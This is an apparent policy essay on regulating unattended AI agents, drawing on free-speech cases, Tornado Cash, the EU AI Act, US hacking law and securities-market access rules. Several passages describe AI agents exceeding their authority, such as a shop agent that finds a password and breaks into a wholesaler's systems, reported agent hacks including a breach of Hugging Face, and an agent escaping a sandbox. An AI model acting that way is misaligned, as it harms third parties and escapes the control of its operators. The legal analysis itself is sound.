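A ban on publishing scaffolds would almost immediately face a free-speech challenge in the United States. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it, which in practice included posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that source code can be expression and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never issued a new one.

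*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is therefore the safer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said that courts should consider what code does, and that the government may regulate code to serve an important interest if the regulation restricts no more speech than necessary. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit used similar reasoning to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

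Although code is speech, a court could still uphold a ban on scaffolds. The government would argue that it was regulating what a scaffold does, as in *Corley*, and preventing harm from unattended agents is surely an important interest. It would be harder to show that a ban restricts no more speech than it has to, because a scaffold works just as well with a person approving every action. The DVD program in *Corley* had one main function, which Congress had specifically outlawed.

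Congress could try to ban only scaffolds that lack a pause for approval. Publishing the short loop shown earlier would then be a crime only if the seventh line were missing, and any reader could delete that line. The ban would also cover tutorials such as the one by Lieret and colleagues, which explain how agents work and illustrate it with code. A court seems unlikely to accept that much restriction of speech for so little protection. People who write scaffolds may even have a stronger free-speech claim than developers of open-weight models, since people write and read source code but not weights.

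### Tornado Cash

The US government more recently tried to act against free software that nobody can switch off. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools many users' deposits so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money comes out. It runs as "smart contracts", programs stored on a blockchain, and its creators made some of them impossible to change. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which barred Americans from using it.

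A group of users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the court held that the sanctions law lets the Treasury block only "property", and that contracts nobody can alter are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors had more success against a person, Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The mixer had facilitated more than $1 billion in illegal transactions, according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back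 to April 2027* (2026) reported in August that she had moved the retrial on the remaining charges to 26 April 2027 without yet ruling on his request.

The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, warned the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code others later misuse. That seems too broad, because the jury convicted him on a charge of running a business that moved money, and prosecutors described Tornado Cash as a service. How much of that service Storm's team operated is still in dispute. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* quotes the Fund's chief executive, Amanda Tuminelli, accusing the government of misrepresenting how the user interface worked. Congress may also change the law, since a bipartisan bill from February 2026 would protect code developers from criminal prosecution.

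### How a scaffold differs from a mixer

The Fifth Circuit's ruling would give scaffold authors little protection. The court interpreted the word "property" in a sanctions law and didn't decide whether Congress could prohibit publication. A new statute on scaffolds wouldn't have to mention property. Scaffolds can also be changed. The foundation behind OpenClaw can release a new version with an approval step, while nobody could alter Tornado Cash's immutable contracts.

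Storm's conviction doesn't transfer easily either. A mixer moves its users' money, so prosecutors could apply an existing offence, whereas someone who publishes a free scaffold usually takes no part in what users do with it. The developer of smolagents has no list of shops that run it overnight. Someone who hosts agents for paying customers, keeps their passwords and knows that some of them commit fraud would be in a much weaker position, and a law could bind such a business without restricting publication. On this view, a developer's legal exposure depends mainly on what they operate, and many volunteer projects don't operate any service.

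Enforcement would also be harder than it was against Tornado Cash, whose users all sent money to the same few addresses on a public blockchain, where investigators could watch it arrive. Each copy of a scaffold runs separately on its owner's machine. Driving users away from the original mixer also does real damage, because a new copy with three depositors hides very little, whereas a copied scaffold works just as well for one person as for a million. If GitHub deleted 99.9% of OpenClaw's roughly 73,000 forks, about 73 would remain, and anyone who still wanted the program could copy it from any of them.

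A rule about default settings might achieve more than a ban on publication, because many agents may be running unattended only because nobody changed the defaults. A legislature could require organisations that distribute scaffolds to ship them with scheduled checks like OpenClaw's turned off and approval required for purchases. Owners could change either setting. ZeroClaw already ships with its supervised mode on. The rule wouldn't stop anyone who wanted an unattended agent. It would still regulate code to some extent and might face a court challenge, but people would remain free to publish and discuss any scaffold they liked.

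Open weights weaken even a successful ban on scaffolds. A shop owner with a downloaded coding model could ask it to write the agent loop, without visiting any site that might host a forbidden scaffold. A developer could train a model it hosts to refuse such requests, though this would also hinder programmers who need loops for harmless reasons. It couldn't change the copies people already have. No company would be supplying the shop owner with model access, and no one else would have written the scaffold, so the owner would be the only person left to hold responsible.

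## Rules for the people and firms that run agents

The owner is the obvious person to hold responsible for the shop's agent. They let it run without approval, gave it the payment account login, and keep any profit it makes. They can turn approvals back on or lower the spending limit in about a minute. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, criminal law has traditionally treated a technology's operator as the responsible party.

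A deployer also controls much of what makes an agent risky. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the improved version of Anthropic's shopkeeping agent did much better in the company's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. They argue that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. The deployer chooses most of these, and the developer can't foresee them all.

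### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A shop owner who uses an agent for the business is therefore a deployer, but someone whose agent sorts their holiday photos isn't.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for use in eight listed areas, such as education, employment and the courts. The delivery company's agent would probably count, because the employment category covers decisions about ending a working relationship. The shop's agent probably wouldn't, and neither would most coding assistants. The classification doesn't depend on whether anyone watches the agent or how long it runs.

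The intended use of a general-purpose agent can be hard to determine. The European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider, the company that supplies it, rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the provider's other material showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable. Even so, a provider that words all this material carefully could keep its agent out of the high-risk class.

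If the delivery company then used that agent to suspend couriers, it would legally become the provider and take on a provider's heavier duties. The original vendor would normally have to supply documents, information about known limitations and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. In that case, the delivery company could have the most demanding duties and very little information about the system.

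Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

Article 26 contains the deployer's side of the arrangement. Deployers must:

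- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, if they control those logs.

Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between the two articles. The provider must specify how people should oversee the system, but in their view the deployer's general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. On their reading, the delivery company might comply by training its clerk and letting the clerk refuse suspensions, even if the clerk kept approving one every seven seconds. A court could take a stricter view, especially if the instructions required someone to read each case.

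The EU has delayed all of these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, partly because the technical standards were late. National authorities will then do most of the enforcement. They can demand documents, inspect a firm's premises unannounced and, under certain conditions, obtain source code. A suspended courier can complain to them but can't sue under the AI Act, though other EU laws may give the courier a claim.

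### Responsibility spread over many hands

Suppose a mapping service fails, 300 couriers appear late, and the delivery company's agent proposes suspending them all. The model's developer may know that the model handles missing data badly. The software vendor wrote the instruction to treat repeated lateness as misconduct. The delivery company knew about the failure but did not know how it would affect the agent.

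Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. The AI Act deals with it largely by requiring companies to pass information from the model's developer to the vendor and then to the deployer. They argue that this isn't enough for agents, because some risks arise only after someone has connected a model to particular tools in a particular setting, so the developer can't disclose them in advance.

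The same problem comes up after an accident. Providers must report a serious incident if they can establish a causal link to their system, but each company may hold only part of the evidence. The vendor might blame the mapping service, and the developer might blame the vendor's instructions.

Putting every duty on the deployer wouldn't solve this, since the delivery company can't examine or retrain the model. But some duties require no knowledge of the model. A deployer can limit an agent's credentials, keep logs, and name the person who must read each proposed suspension. An inspector could then prove a breach by showing that nobody had read the 300 proposals, without working out whose mistake made the couriers look late.

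### The intent gap in US hacking law

The White House prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether existing law covers rogue agents.

For example, suppose the shop's agent is looking for cheaper chargers one night. It finds a wholesaler's password on a public web page, logs in and damages the stock records, and the wholesaler spends $40,000 on repairs. An owner who did this personally would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. But the owner was asleep and had only asked the agent to keep chargers in stock.

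The CFAA prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue under it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The wholesaler has lost enough, but would struggle to show that the owner intended the break-in.

A prosecutor would have the same difficulty. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, as saying that he wouldn't look to a CFAA charge for the recent agent hacks. It would be different if the owner had told the agent to break in, because the agent would then just be the owner's tool.

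Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's July breach would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". This is a fair complaint about the result, but the substitution adds the knowledge a prosecutor would need to prove, because an employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known what they were doing.

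Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks ignorance becomes a weaker excuse with each incident, because only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they could. His argument is more persuasive against a large developer than against the shop's owner. The owner may have read that agents sometimes hack into things without knowing that this agent was doing it that night, and ignoring a known risk is closer to recklessness than to intent.

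Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose that courts should sometimes treat an agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to a developer, deployer, integrator or user, according to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Under their proposal, a court would consider, among other factors, how far the agent went beyond its instructions and whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles.

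The shop's agent did both, so a court might call the break-in intentional. The court would still have to decide whether to attribute the break-in to the owner or the developer. The approach also seems better suited to compensating the wholesaler than to imprisoning the owner for something they didn't know about.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap with a recklessness standard. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. MeriTalk reports that the bill would apply provisions of the CFAA to operators, meaning deployers, who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.

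The first part of this test is easy to meet, since the shop's owner knows they are running an agent. The second part is harder to interpret because an agent has no mental state that the law recognises, so a court would presumably ask whether the operator was reckless. This reading fits Hawley's remark, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that the bill would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

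Hawley also said that users would face criminal liability if they knowingly deployed an agent and allowed it to commit crimes. An owner who was asleep at the time would not be liable if "allowed" means that the user knew about the crime, but might be if it includes failing to take precautions.

In criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An owner who confined the agent to a sandbox with a small spending limit would have a good defence if it escaped anyway. The defence would be much weaker for an owner who gave the agent command-line access, turned off the sandbox and ignored a log showing that it had tried other people's passwords the week before.

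Developers, by contrast, would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, was capable of hacking. Without the "reason to know" standard, a developer could avoid liability by not testing for hacking ability. The meaning of "reasonable safeguards" would still be open to argument.

Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence under the CFAA. A suit could stop a dangerous agent sooner than a criminal trial would. Bailey is less sure that changing the CFAA would help, since laws like it are not supposed to single out a particular technology.

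The bill covers only hacking, so it doesn't ban unattended agents. The shop's agent could run by itself for years without breaching the bill, as long as it never hacked anyone. If it ordered 4,000 chargers instead of 40, the bill wouldn't apply. A programmer who approved every step of a break-in could be liable, even though the agent wasn't acting unattended.

It could still change how deployers behave. Those who limit an agent's access and check its logs could more easily show that they weren't reckless. Clicking "approve" without reading would be much weaker evidence of care, particularly if prosecutors could point to tests like Anthropic's.

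### Excuses and contracts

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that they can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

If the wholesaler sued in California, AB 316 would bar the shop's owner from arguing in defence that the agent had acted by itself. The owner could still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable, that something else had damaged the records, or that others shared the fault. The law doesn't create strict liability, which would make the owner pay however careful they had been. Mondaq notes that records of testing, monitoring and human oversight may therefore matter more to the defence.

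The excuse was already weak. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for incorrect advice from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own answer. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, under American agency law a program is a tool of the person using it. Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, an order placed by software can bind the software's user even if no person reviewed it. The shop's owner would probably have to pay for the 4,000 chargers.

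A ban would add little deterrence against mistakes that harm the agent's owner, who already has a reason to avoid them. It could add much more where the harm falls on other people. When a delivery company wrongly suspends a courier, it loses a little capacity, but the courier loses their income.

Contracts can shift these costs again. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can't stop the wholesaler from suing the provider, since the wholesaler never agreed to it. But if the wholesaler sued only the shop's owner, the owner might not be able to recover anything from the provider, even if a fault in the model contributed to the break-in.

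These terms give deployers another reason to watch their agents but give the developer less reason to fix its model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn, from experience in the United States, that passing risk to end users can undermine safety when those users lack practical control. A legislature that binds deployers could also limit these terms so that developers remain liable for faults only they can fix.

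Early lawsuits over OpenAI's agents don't raise the question of whether an agent's developer or its operator should pay, because OpenAI was both. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI has responded by pointing out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

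### How large a fine has to be

A firm that stops paying a reviewer saves money every year. A fine makes this a bad bargain if:

chance of having to pay × fine > saving

Suppose dropping the reviewer saves $50,000 a year and the fine is $500,000. For the expected fine to exceed the saving, the yearly chance of having to pay it must be more than 10% ($50,000 ÷ $500,000). The figures in this example are invented unless attributed to a law or a draft law.

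A firm is less likely to be fined than to be detected, because an authority must also attribute the agent to the firm and prove that nobody reviewed the agent's actions. If the chances of detection, attribution and proof are 50%, 80% and 50%, the overall chance of a fine is 20%, which deters the firm. If they are 30%, 60% and 50%, the overall chance is 9%, and the firm saves money on average by breaking the rule.

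Random inspections alone would probably not reach 10%. A German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national authority that will enforce the AI Act. If all 100 people spent 200 days a year on inspections, and each inspection took one person ten days, they could inspect 2,000 firms a year. With 200,000 firms running agents, each would have a 1% chance of being inspected that year. Even if every inspection uncovered every breach, the fine would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh a $50,000 saving. Complaints and tips from employees would help inspectors choose better targets.

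Legislatures often limit fines for small firms, which makes deterrence harder. Under the AI Act, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two. A recruitment agency with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. If it saved €50,000 a year by dropping a reviewer, the chance of paying that fine would have to exceed 83% to deter it.

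The amount an authority can collect also matters:

| Deployer | Yearly gain from breaking the rule | Amount the authority can collect | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that can pay the full fine | $50,000 | $500,000 | More than 10% |
| Shop with only $100,000 to lose | $50,000 | $100,000 | More than 50% |
| Person at home | $2,000 | $5,000 | More than 40% |
| Fraudster with no traceable assets | $50,000 | $0 | No chance is high enough |

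Prison or the loss of a licence could deter people who can't pay. Compulsory insurance might also help, since an insurer would pay the victims and might refuse to cover a deployer that kept no logs. The panel on rogue agents that Keith covered discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, including a proposal that drew on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accident insurance. Requiring insurance for every shop agent would go much further, and the fraudster wouldn't buy it.

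The sum also applies only if deployers weigh the penalty before acting. A large company may fear bad publicity more than a fine, while many small owners may never have heard of the rule. For those owners, clear instructions and safer default settings could improve compliance more than a bigger penalty.

### Firms and people at home

Firms are much easier to investigate than individuals. They keep invoices, payroll records and logs, so an inspector can check who was on duty when an agent made 500 decisions at 2 a.m. If the firm has no night staff, probably no one was supervising the agent. Employees may also report a breach, and EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act.

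A firm may not know about all of its own agents. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out that an employee can start one without telling the IT or legal department. If a ban punished only firms that knew about their agents, a firm could avoid punishment by never checking. A legislature could require firms to keep a list of their agents, with the credentials each one holds and the person responsible for it. An inspector could then compare the list with the firm's logins and payments.

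A person running an agent at home may have no colleagues or payroll, and the only log may be on their own computer. Finding such people through inspections would mean searching private homes, which few legislatures would accept when the agent might only be sorting photos. The authorities would usually learn about a home agent after it had harmed someone.

The BOTS Act of 2016 is an American precedent for rules aimed at people who use automation. It prohibits people from getting around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, and from selling tickets they know were obtained that way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law along with state attorneys general, announced its first cases in January 2021, just over four years after the law passed.

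A ban on unattended agents could face a similar delay, and it would be harder to enforce in at least one respect. Ticket sellers can look for one buyer using many accounts or evading a purchase limit, and they have a reason to help investigators. A wholesaler that receives an ordinary order for chargers sees nothing unusual and has no reason to complain. But the FTC's delay could reflect its priorities as much as the difficulty of finding offenders, so it doesn't show how often a better-funded authority would succeed.

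The BOTS Act is also narrower than a ban on unattended agents. It prohibits evading a ticket seller's controls and reselling tickets obtained that way, but not automated buying itself, so an investigator doesn't have to prove that nobody was watching the program. A ban on unattended agents could include similar offences, such as using an agent to exceed a spending cap, which would leave evidence even if the deployer kept no record of human review.

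### Keeping records when the model is a download

A deployer's duties don't depend on where the model runs. If the shop's owner switches to an open-weight model, AB 316 still applies because the owner "used" an AI system, and the Hawley–Murphy bill could still apply because the owner knowingly runs the agent. An owner who altered the model would also have "modified" it under AB 316. Choosing a version with its safeguards removed might help prove recklessness.

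But an investigator can no longer ask a developer for the account holder's name or the text of the requests. The only complete record may be the scaffold's log on the owner's computer.

A ban could require deployers to keep that log and a separate record of human approvals. It could also borrow the rule on proof from California's SB 947, which would make missing records count against the deployer. This would work best against firms, because an inspector can compare the log with their other records. For example, payroll records could expose a forged 3 a.m. approval by showing that nobody was working then.

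A person at home could delete the log or write false approvals into it, and there might be no other record to check the approvals against. The wholesaler's and the payment service's records wouldn't show whether the owner had been awake.

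## How securities regulators control automated trading at the point of access

Someone who runs an agent at home can forge the record of their approvals, and a regulator may have nothing to check it against. Securities regulators face a similar difficulty with trading programs, which are easy to write and can trade shares all day without anyone approving each order. According to India Today NE's *Why algo trading is vital for an efficient capital market*, automated trading accounts for more than half the volume on India's National Stock Exchange.

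Regulators put duties on brokers, because a trading program can't do anything on a stock exchange until a broker lets its orders through. For the most part, they chose this over licensing everyone who writes such a program or requiring a person to confirm every order.

### The end of "naked" access

American law requires the members of a stock exchange to be registered brokers, and each broker sends its orders under its own identifier. By 2010 some brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds use that identifier to send orders to an exchange without going through the broker's systems. If nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange, the arrangement was called "unfiltered" or "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for all these trades but might not know about them.

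The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a program that places 1,000 orders a second. Suppose it malfunctions and keeps ordering 300 shares at $20 each, and the broker takes two minutes to notice:

1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

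Under the rule, a broker's controls have to work before an order reaches the market. The broker must design them to block:

- orders that would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones;
- orders that break trading rules, or that the customer may not place;
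- orders from anyone the broker has not authorised.

The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. Some brokers used to accept a customer's assurance that it had its own checks. Now a broker can hand over particular checks only to a customer that is a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. Unlike a spending limit in the shop's scaffold, a limit under this rule is controlled by someone other than the person running the program.

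The rule applies whether or not a person approved an order, and it covers trades that a broker's staff enter by hand as well as those from a program. Some commenters wanted the SEC to limit it to the riskiest kinds of access, but the SEC replied that a human error or a computer fault can cause trouble however the order arrives. Inspectors therefore don't have to work out who was watching the trading, which is the hardest thing to prove under a ban on unattended agents. For the same reason, the rule doesn't ban unattended trading, and a fund can leave its program running with nobody present as long as the broker's limits remain in effect.

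The SEC also closed a gap in its draft rule. Some alternative trading systems, which are private markets that match orders for shares outside the exchanges, accept investors who aren't brokers. Under the draft, no broker would have had to check those investors' orders. The final rule requires the broker that operates the market to check them. Without this change, traders could have avoided the checks by moving their business there.

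Some commenters thought exchanges should check orders, since every order on an exchange would then face the same test. The SEC allowed exchanges to add checks but kept the main responsibility with brokers. This makes practical sense because a customer could stay under a limit at each of ten exchanges and still spend far more than it can afford, and its broker is better placed to notice.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

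Brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Just over a year later, a broker called Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own trading software. Knight was no minor firm, since its trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what happened:

1. In late July 2012, Knight updated a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had disabled the part that told it when an order was complete.
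2. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error involving the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
3. When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders activated the old code. It kept buying and selling shares to complete orders that it had already completed.
4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to those servers too.

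By the time Knight stopped the program about 45 minutes later, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Its eventual loss averaged just over $10 million for each minute the program ran.

Knight's account that collected these stray trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions had built up evenly, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second. A limit that automatically blocked further orders could have stopped the program almost immediately.

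Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a screen. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Because people were watching the program while it lost the firm's money, a ban on unattended trading would have made no difference.

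Another control rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it didn't apply to these orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. A check that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it would have been more useful, but Knight had none.

Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

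The penalty was only 2.6% of the loss, so it can't have added much to Knight's reasons for being careful. Knight already had a strong financial interest in a working limit, a legal duty to have one, and an annual certificate signed by its chief executive. The certificate was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The firm's reviews had never considered what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. For agents, a written description of the limit wouldn't be enough, so a regulator should probably require gatekeepers to send a test order above the limit and show that their system refuses it.

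Knight was also responsible for checking its own orders, much as OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the Hugging Face breach. When the same firm runs the program and the checks, it helps to have a second barrier that another organisation controls.

### Europe's two layers of control

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a program decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". That is very close to a definition of an unattended agent, but Article 17 permits such trading subject to conditions. Firms must tell their regulator that they trade this way, test their systems, set trading limits and keep records. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must check that the clients are suitable, hold them to preset limits,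 and remain responsible for their compliance.

Technical standards under Article 17 require a firm to test a trading program away from the live market and then introduce it cautiously, for example with a cap on the value of its orders. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at every trading venue at once, a capability known in the standards as "kill functionality".

One of these standards resembles Osogami's proposed limit on consecutive actions. After a certain number of repeated executions, the firm's system must disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on. This shows that a legal limit on automated repetition can work as an ordinary engineering requirement. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the firm chooses the number and the staff member might restart the system with no more thought than the delivery company's clerk gives to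 a suspension.

Article 48 adds the second barrier by putting duties on the venues. They must be able to reject orders above set price or volume thresholds and to halt trading when prices move sharply. Their members must test trading programs before using them and label the orders each program generates. If a member loses control of a program, the labels let the venue find and cancel the program's orders without waiting for the member's staff to work out what is wrong.

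### India's rules for amateurs

The American and European rules mainly deal with professional firms. India has also had to deal with people who write trading programs at home and connect them to their brokers through an API, the kind of interface an agent uses to call a model. India is therefore the closest parallel to a rule on unattended agents.

Suppose an investor in Mumbai connects an agent like the shop's to a brokerage account. Under SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India, the treatment depends on who made the agent and how fast it trades. The stock exchanges have since filled in the details:

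| Who made the program | What the exchange requires | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| The investor, for up to 10 orders a second | No registration, but a standard tag on every order | The investor's own system |
| The investor, for more than 10 orders a second | Registration through the broker, and a unique identifier on every order | The investor's own system |
| A vendor | Approval of the vendor and of each program, and a unique identifier on every order | The broker's servers |

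The rules in the second and third rows put most of the burden on people who trade very fast or sell programs to others. An investor who registers a homemade program may share it with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents, but not with other investors.

In all three rows, orders go through a broker. Brokers can no longer offer open APIs. Each connection needs a key tied to one client and vendor, and a fixed internet address that the broker has approved, so that an order can be traced to an account and a machine. Customers harmed by a vendor's program complain to the broker, because the vendor is legally the broker's agent. SEBI controls vendors without regulating them itself, by forbidding brokers to deal with any that the exchanges haven't approved.

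The exchanges must also keep a kill switch that stops the orders from one identified program. That precision would have helped Knight's staff, who could see the damage but not its source. The switch is less precise for slow homemade programs, because they all share the standard tag. To stop one of them, the exchange would presumably have to ask the broker to cut off the investor's key.

#### A label that needs no proof of absence

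The National Stock Exchange (NSE) classifies every order that a client sends through an API as algorithmic, however slow the program is, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). The label applies even if the investor reads and confirms each order before the program sends it.

This shortcut is inaccurate but easy to test, and the label burdens careful investors very little. The same shortcut would do more harm in a ban, because it would forbid supervised programs along with unattended ones. It can also miss automated orders, since an agent that used the broker's ordinary website as a person would might look like a manual trader, especially if it traded slowly.

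The registration threshold is based on order speed and has little to do with autonomy. Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE's circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025), a guide from one of India's largest brokers, explains that the limit of 10 orders a second applies separately to each segment of each exchange. NSE's main share-trading session lasts six and a quarter hours, or 22,500 seconds, so a program could place 225,000 orders a day there without registration. The Mumbai investor's agent would place very few orders if it ran every half hour. Because an agent usually needs at least one model call to decide on an order, few agents will probably trade fast enough to need registration.

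The rules still restrict agents below the threshold, where orders must come from an identified investor and a fixed address and pass the broker's risk checks. NSE also forbids algorithms from placing market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. This protects an agent's owner from some very bad trades.

Vendors who sell agents built on language models would fall under SEBI's stricter rules for "black box" programs, whose logic the user can't see. The vendor must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each program, and register the program again whenever its logic changes. These rules suit a fixed trading strategy much better than an agent. If the developer of the underlying model updates it, the agent may trade differently even though the vendor hasn't changed any code, and the vendor may not know that anything has changed.

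#### Fourteen months to build the gate

The framework was due to start on 1 August 2025, but brokers and vendors asked for more time. SEBI (2025) eventually set 1 April 2026 as the date for full compliance, almost fourteen months after the original circular. In Mint's *Why are brokerages struggling to implement algo trading for retail investors?* (2025), an executive at Kotak Securities blamed the delay on the time brokers need to build a library of ready-made trading programs into their platforms for investors to choose from.

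To hurry brokers along, SEBI barred those that missed its interim deadlines from taking on new retail customers for API trading, starting 5 January 2026. A regulator can threaten a licensed firm with lost business without having to fine it.

The rules also led brokers to compete to offer their own strategies, according to Mint's *Sebi’s algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies* (2026). A broker that sells its own strategies while deciding which vendors to admit has a conflict of interest. A similar rule for AI agents could strengthen the largest companies at the expense of independent developers.

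### The failed attempt to inspect the code

In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, tried to go further than controlling access. Its proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) would have required risk limits and testing. It would also have made some firms register because they used algorithms and connected directly to an exchange, even if they had no customers. Firms would have had to keep a repository of their source code and open it to the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena.

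Trading firms keep their code secret, and many objected. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need the commissioners' approval to demand code, and only firms with large trading volumes would have to register. The dispute continued, and the agency withdrew the whole proposal in 2020. Its chairman at the time, Heath Tarbert, criticised both the plan to register firms that held no customer money and the access to source code without a subpoena. The CFTC instead adopted broad principles for exchanges, including a duty to put all electronic orders through risk controls before they are executed.

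Regulation AT failed largely because of objections to registration and confidentiality, so its failure doesn't show that regulators can learn nothing from code. A careful reviewer might have found the fault in Knight's old program. But source code would reveal much less about an agent. An inspector who read the shop agent's nine-line loop could tell whether it pauses for approval, but not what the model will try to buy tomorrow. A limit on order size works even if nobody can predict that.

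### Do the controls work?

The public evidence overrepresents failures, because large ones often lead to investigations while blocked orders rarely make the news. One British case involved both an automatic block and a human check. In May 2024 the UK's financial regulators fined Citigroup's London trading business £61.6 million for an error made two years earlier. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares had entered an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked part of the order, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it.

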